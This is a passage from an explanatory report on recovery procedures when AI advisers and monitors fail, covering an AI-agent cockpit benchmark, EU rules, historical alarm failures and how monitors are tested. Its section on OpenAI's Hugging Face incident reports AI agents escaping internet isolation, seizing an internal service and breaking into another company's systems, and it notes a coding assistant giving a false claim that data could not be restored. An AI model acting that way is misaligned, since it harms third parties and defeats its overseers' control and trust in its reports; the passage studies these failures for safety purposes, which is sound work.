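The centre could also accept less traffic while the adviser is working. If planners decide that a sector may stay above its manual limit for no more than six minutes, three aircraft can leave in that time, so the normal maximum is 15. This gives up half of the extra capacity that the adviser was meant to add. Managers may not like that, but by doing the calculation they at least have to choose between capacity and recovery time before a failure.

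Before returning the adviser to service, the supervisor needs to know how much good advice is enough. Suppose the adviser makes 300 suggestions in the background and none is unsafe. The true rate of unsafe suggestions could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 ÷ 300). A sector that handles 100 suggestions a day might then get one unsafe suggestion a day. A shorter check may be reasonable after an outage with a known cause, because nobody has reason to think the advice has changed. If the adviser gave wrong advice that nobody can explain, 300 good suggestions are weak evidence that it is safe to use again.

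### Having an AI agent carry out the procedure

If people are slow to find the right page, an organisation might want an AI agent to carry out the emergency procedure for them. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models can do this in a simulated cockpit. The model plays the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates the switches, while a human pilot is assumed to keep flying the aircraft. The model can change controls such as the fuel selector, but the engine restarts only if the model has met the conditions for a restart.

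The researchers wrote 73 tasks from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal and never broke a safety rule. Breaking a rule failed the run even if the model later corrected the mistake. They ran 12 models three times on each task. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, and the worst in 12.3%.

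GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its runs. In most of its failures, it achieved the critical result, such as a running engine, but left some other item undone. Such omissions were also the most common failure across all the models, accounting for about two thirds of the 1,604 failed runs. Teams working from memory in the operating-room trials made similar omissions.

The best model also succeeded on all three runs in only 53.4% of tasks, or 39 of the 73. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the figure would have been about 38% (0.726³). So it was fairly dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and an organisation could in principle find out which procedures an agent handles well. But models left out steps that they had carried out in other runs of the same task, so one successful run isn't enough to approve an agent for a procedure.

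The models had neither the text of the emergency procedures nor a tool for looking up a checklist, so the benchmark tests agents working from memory and general knowledge. Some models made the same mistakes for the same reasons, choosing actions that are sensible for aircraft in general but conflict with the handbook for that aircraft. An agent with the right checklist might do much better, as people do, and newer models may also score higher. The experiment included no human pilots, so it can't show whether an agent is better or worse than a person.

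Whatever its score, the agent should not be the assistant that failed. In an outage, a fallback stored inside the assistant is unavailable too. If the assistant is giving wrong advice because of bad data, it may use the same data to choose the wrong procedure. The flight simulator crews whose electronic checklist pointed to the wrong engine show how readily people follow a page that a computer has picked. After his database disappeared, Lemkin also got wrong information from the coding assistant, which generated a message that the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function himself and it worked.

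A second AI system may depend on the same cloud service, radar data or underlying model as the one that failed. A printed card and a separate off switch are cheap and don't depend on any of these. Staff can still use another AI system to help with the later steps, once a person has made the traffic safe and checked that its data is sound.

### What the rules require

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to recovery. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe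 plans.

Neither article requires anyone to test the manual fallback with the people who would use it. Article 14's "safe state" is a state of the AI system, so the conflict-resolution adviser could halt safely and still leave two controllers to manage 18 aircraft. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify an exercise in which the system fails.

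These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the running of some critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act affects aviation mostly indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

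In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). They cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and are not binding until EASA adopts them. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning included objectives for designers to build a system that can diagnose a failure, propose a solution to the user, and help the user carry it out. This helps when only part of a system has failed. If the advice itself is wrong, the recovery plan would come from the same source, so the user would still need a printed fallback.

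In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners in several other countries published guidance for industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require plants to test anything.

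The rules that come closest to requiring a test with people are older and don't mention AI. IFATCA notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization already requires air traffic services to develop and publish contingency plans, including alternative means of communication and coordination with neighbouring units. The EU's rules on controller licences require refresher training in abnormal and emergency situations. A centre could use that training to practise losing an AI adviser, but it could probably also comply by practising for something else, such as an aircraft with an engine fire, as some of the centres that Shorrock and Straeter visited did.

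| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it asks for | Does it require a test of the fallback with its users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People can override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The same | Robustness, possibly through backup plans | No |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Trustworthy AI, including human factors | Cannot, as a proposal |
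| December 2025 guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | Oversight, fail-safe mechanisms, attention to manual skill | Cannot, as voluntary guidance |
| EU controller licensing rules | In force | Refresher training for abnormal situations | Requires practice, but not of this failure in particular |

Organisations may put off planning for AI failure unless a rule requires it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in England's National Health Service. When the systems went live, data protection and purchasing were relatively complete. Staff readiness, local testing, and the rules for monitoring and stopping the AI were less complete, and staff had no clear way to raise disagreements with the AI's output. In both cases, staff could have started using the AI before anyone had decided when they should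 switch it off. Two deployments can't represent a whole health service, and nobody checked whether a second assessor would have given the same scores.

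## Recovering from a failed AI monitor

An AI monitor can fail silently, as a conflict alert can. Its screen shows no warnings whether nothing is wrong or the monitor has stopped working, so the operator has no reason to open a recovery procedure. A failed AI assistant still leaves advice that somebody can check.

### How much silence reveals

Suppose a working monitor raises an average of two alerts per eight-hour shift, at random times. It will raise none in about 14% of shifts (e⁻²), so one silent shift is weak evidence that it has failed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has already failed when the shift begins, one silent shift raises that chance to only about 0.7%. Three silent shifts in a row raise it to about 29%, but by then a failed monitor would have missed about six alerts.

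Silence is a stronger sign that a monitor has failed when it normally sends frequent alerts. A working monitor that averages 20 alerts a shift has less than a 1% chance of sending none in a given two-hour period.

Scheduled tests find a failure much sooner. If the monitor receives a test signal every 15 minutes and each test exposes any failure, a failure goes unnoticed for at most 15 minutes. The average is 7.5 minutes, because a failure is equally likely to start at any point between two tests. At two alerts a shift, the monitor would miss about one alert for every 32 failures.

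This schedule also produces 32 test signals a shift, or 16 for every real alert. Operators who had to acknowledge all of them might start dismissing real alerts too. Software could send and check the signals instead, and notify the operator only when a test fails. The screen should still show the time of the last successful test, in case the testing software fails.

The 7.5-minute figure is also correct only if the test covers the whole path from the event to the operator. A test that only checks whether the program is running will not detect one that runs but fails to do its job.

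### Three monitors that were not working

Official investigations describe three cases in which non-AI monitors were not working before an accident. Each time, someone in the organisation knew about the problem but did not act on it or did not tell the people who needed to know.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in North America without power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid data, so operators could still have found problems by searching their screens. They did not know they needed to, because FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for a failure of the alarm system.

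The server running the alarm software failed at 2:41. The software moved to a backup server while still stalled, and the backup failed at 2:54. Both failures automatically paged the computer support staff, who worked on the problem without telling the operators. At 3:08 the support staff restarted the main server. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff believed they had fixed the problem because the server's diagnostics showed every expected process running, and they did not check with the control room.

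*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability organisation NERC, found that operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* gives a slightly earlier time, 3:41, when the control-room lights flickered. By then it was too late to stabilise the grid.

Support staff did not tell the operators that the alarm server had failed, or ask them after the restart whether alarms were arriving. A procedure could have required both of these simple steps. The operators did not notice when a major transmission line went out of service at 3:05. A call at 2:41 would have told them about the alarm failure 24 minutes before that. They would still have had to search many screens by hand, and FirstEnergy did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line. The call could have changed the outcome, but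 only if the operators had found the problem and acted quickly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the US energy secretary called the blackout "largely preventable".

NERC also notes that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO, the regional grid operator, that FirstEnergy had lost a critical function. If warned, MISO and neighbouring companies could have watched FirstEnergy's lines more closely. But one of MISO's own analysis tools was not working properly, and MISO could not fully identify the danger until 4:04.

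The operators did have one symptom. At 2:32 a neighbouring company called about a line that had briefly gone out of service, and FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. As more calls came in, the operators discounted them because the reports conflicted with their outdated information. A symptom-based procedure could have operators test the monitor whenever someone reports an event that it should have caught.

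On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam descended too early and hit high ground about three nautical miles from the airport. A ground-based monitor should have warned the approach controller that the aircraft was too low, but it had given so many false warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had blocked its alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar since February 1995. Only a ring one mile wide outside that area remained active.

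The NTSB's conclusions, reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), state that the unblocked system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the controller to tell the airport tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the accident.

The FAA had no effective procedure for restoring a warning that it had temporarily blocked. Its inspectors noted the blocked alerts in July 1995, but only for information, so nobody had to follow up. The inspection report of April 1997 did not mention them. A written expiry date could have forced a decision before the accident. The FAA adjusted the system and restored it 17 days after the crash, although controllers then received about 18 false alarms a day.

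The controller also failed to follow written procedures. For example, he stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower, although he was still responsible for watching it on radar. The NTSB concluded that following procedure strictly "may have prevented the accident or reduced its severity". It attributed the accident primarily to the crew, who flew the approach badly and did not monitor it effectively.

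A scheduled test would have helped on Guam only if it had checked the software that was blocking alerts. After a crash in Maryland in 1996, an NTSB investigator found heavy paper taped over the loudspeaker for these alerts. In June 1997 the FAA told supervisors to check the loudspeakers as part of their shift checklist, but that check would not have revealed the software problem on Guam. After the Guam crash, the FAA surveyed 105 air traffic staff. They knew someone had to check the alarm at the start of each shift, but disagreed about what to do if the warning system was not working properly.

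The third case involved planned maintenance. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, records in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing 71 people. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was controlling both aircraft and had one controller working at its Zurich centre. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. A programming error in the backup telephone system prevented nearby controllers from getting through. The controller was also moving between two radar displays ten feet apart to handle an unexpected arrival.

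Flight International's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU criticised Skyguide rather than the controller, who was doing a job that needed at least two people. A Skyguide official argued in the Mail & Guardian that the rules allowed a colleague to take a break on a quiet night even when the conflict alert was off. Accounts based on the BFU's report dispute this. Skyguide either had no rule tying staffing to whether the alert was working, as the official's account implies, or had one that staff did not follow.

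A second controller could have worked at one display while the first stayed at the other, and might have noticed the conflict in time, but this would not have solved every problem that night. *Final Report*, a later review of the investigation, explains that the BFU also focused on how crews respond when a controller's instruction may conflict with advice from their onboard collision-avoidance system.

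### When an AI monitor fails only in part

An AI monitor can keep running while failing to detect one kind of problem. It may still raise alerts about other problems, which gives operators even less reason to suspect it. A simple test signal will not reveal this weakness, because the monitor may detect the signal and still miss the real problem.

An organisation could look for such weaknesses by planting realistic examples of the problems the monitor should catch. Suppose the monitor normally catches 90% of them, and staff plant 20 each week and investigate if it catches 14 or fewer. A count that low would occur by chance in only about 1% of weeks at the normal rate, but in about 87% of weeks if the rate fell to 60%. Staff would need to vary the examples and include new kinds of problem, because reusing the same ones would only show that the monitor still catches those.

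False alerts can lead people to weaken a monitor, as the FAA did on Guam. Suppose an AI monitor checks 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. It catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Staff would get about 50 false alerts a day, and only about one alert in 57 would be real. They would probably want to make the monitor less sensitive. A procedure can require them to record what the less sensitive setting will miss, who approved it and when it expires.

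An imperfect monitor can also make people worse at finding what it misses, as Metzger and Parasuraman found with air traffic controllers using a conflict-detection aid. In their framework for human oversight of AI, Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. An operator is in this position if nobody has told them that the monitor is off. The framework helps an organisation assign responsibilities, but it does not test how people respond to missed or false alerts.

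### The response to the Hugging Face incident

Even when a monitor works, people may do too little about its alerts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal security tests in July 2026 in which AI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

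According to OpenAI's longer technical report, the tests ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, including software that reviews an AI agent's actions, so this was not a case of a broken AI monitor. General security tools were still running and raised alerts. The report gives this timeline of the human response.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
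| 27 June | An alert led them to unusual activity by agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After another alert, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and made changes; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | They did not yet know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | |
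| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert and further investigation pointed to their own agents | They stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and began containment |
| 23–25 July | The investigation continued | They shut down work with the related models, then stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

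The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff connected it with the break-in at Hugging Face by following up the evidence and comparing the two companies' findings. They made the connection nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had already detected the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of them. A written stopping rule might have led to a different decision on 27 June. For example, it could require staff to stop any test in which agents are active outside their assigned area, and to get a manager's approval before restarting. Such a rule might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI took action on 5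 July but resumed testing two days later.

Reviewing the agents' past activity before that restart might have helped more. At the time, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the agents' communication with one another was significant. OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs only after the break-in.

OpenAI also ran its product review software on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is evidence that the software can recognise such behaviour, but it does not show how many false alerts the software would have raised during the tests or whether staff would have acted on the real ones.

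Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Their review covered only 7 to 13 July, so the account of what staff did in June and after the break-in comes mainly from OpenAI.

### What the procedure would contain

A recovery procedure could start when the monitor fails a test, someone reports an event it should have caught, or engineers plan to switch it off. The table lists the procedure's main parts and how well the evidence supports each.

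| Part | What staff do | Has it been tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tests | Send a known fault through the whole system at fixed intervals, and plant varied examples | Air traffic staff test their altitude warnings, but the FAA's survey measured what staff knew, not how many failures the tests found |
| Notice to operators | Tell everyone who relies on the monitor, including neighbouring organisations | Inferred from the 2003 blackout |
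| Substitute watch | Assign named people to watch in short turns | Experiments have tested how long people can watch, but not this step as part of a procedure |
| Reduced operation | Cut the work to what the substitute watch can cover | Used in real air traffic outages, without a comparison group |
| Review of what passed unwatched | Search the records from the last successful test onwards | OpenAI reviewed past runs after the Hugging Face incident, without a comparison |
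| Return to service | Repeat the test and ask operators whether the alert reached them | Inferred from the 2003 blackout |

None of the investigations compared people who had such a procedure with people who did not, so the benefit of the whole procedure is inferred. Notice is probably the best step to start with, because it takes little effort and makes the other steps possible.

A substitute watch is harder to provide for an AI monitor, because people can't work at its speed. Suppose a reviewer can check one action a minute for seven hours, or 420 a day. The organisation would need 24 reviewers to cover 10,000 actions a day. Three reviewers could cover only 1,260, so it would have to cut the work to about an eighth of its normal level. These figures are optimistic, because reviewers' attention would fade long before the seven hours were up. The organisation could instead suspend only irreversible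 actions and accept some risk on the others.

A second copy of the same AI monitor would probably share its weaknesses. A simpler check that works differently may catch fewer problems overall but still catch some that the AI monitor misses.

The sooner staff discover the failure, the fewer actions they have to review. At 10,000 actions a day, a failure that lasts 7.5 minutes leaves about 52 actions to check, while one that lasts nine days leaves 90,000. Staff could use the repaired monitor to search a large backlog if it first catches planted examples of what it had been missing. They also need complete records, stored where neither the monitor nor the system it watches can change them.
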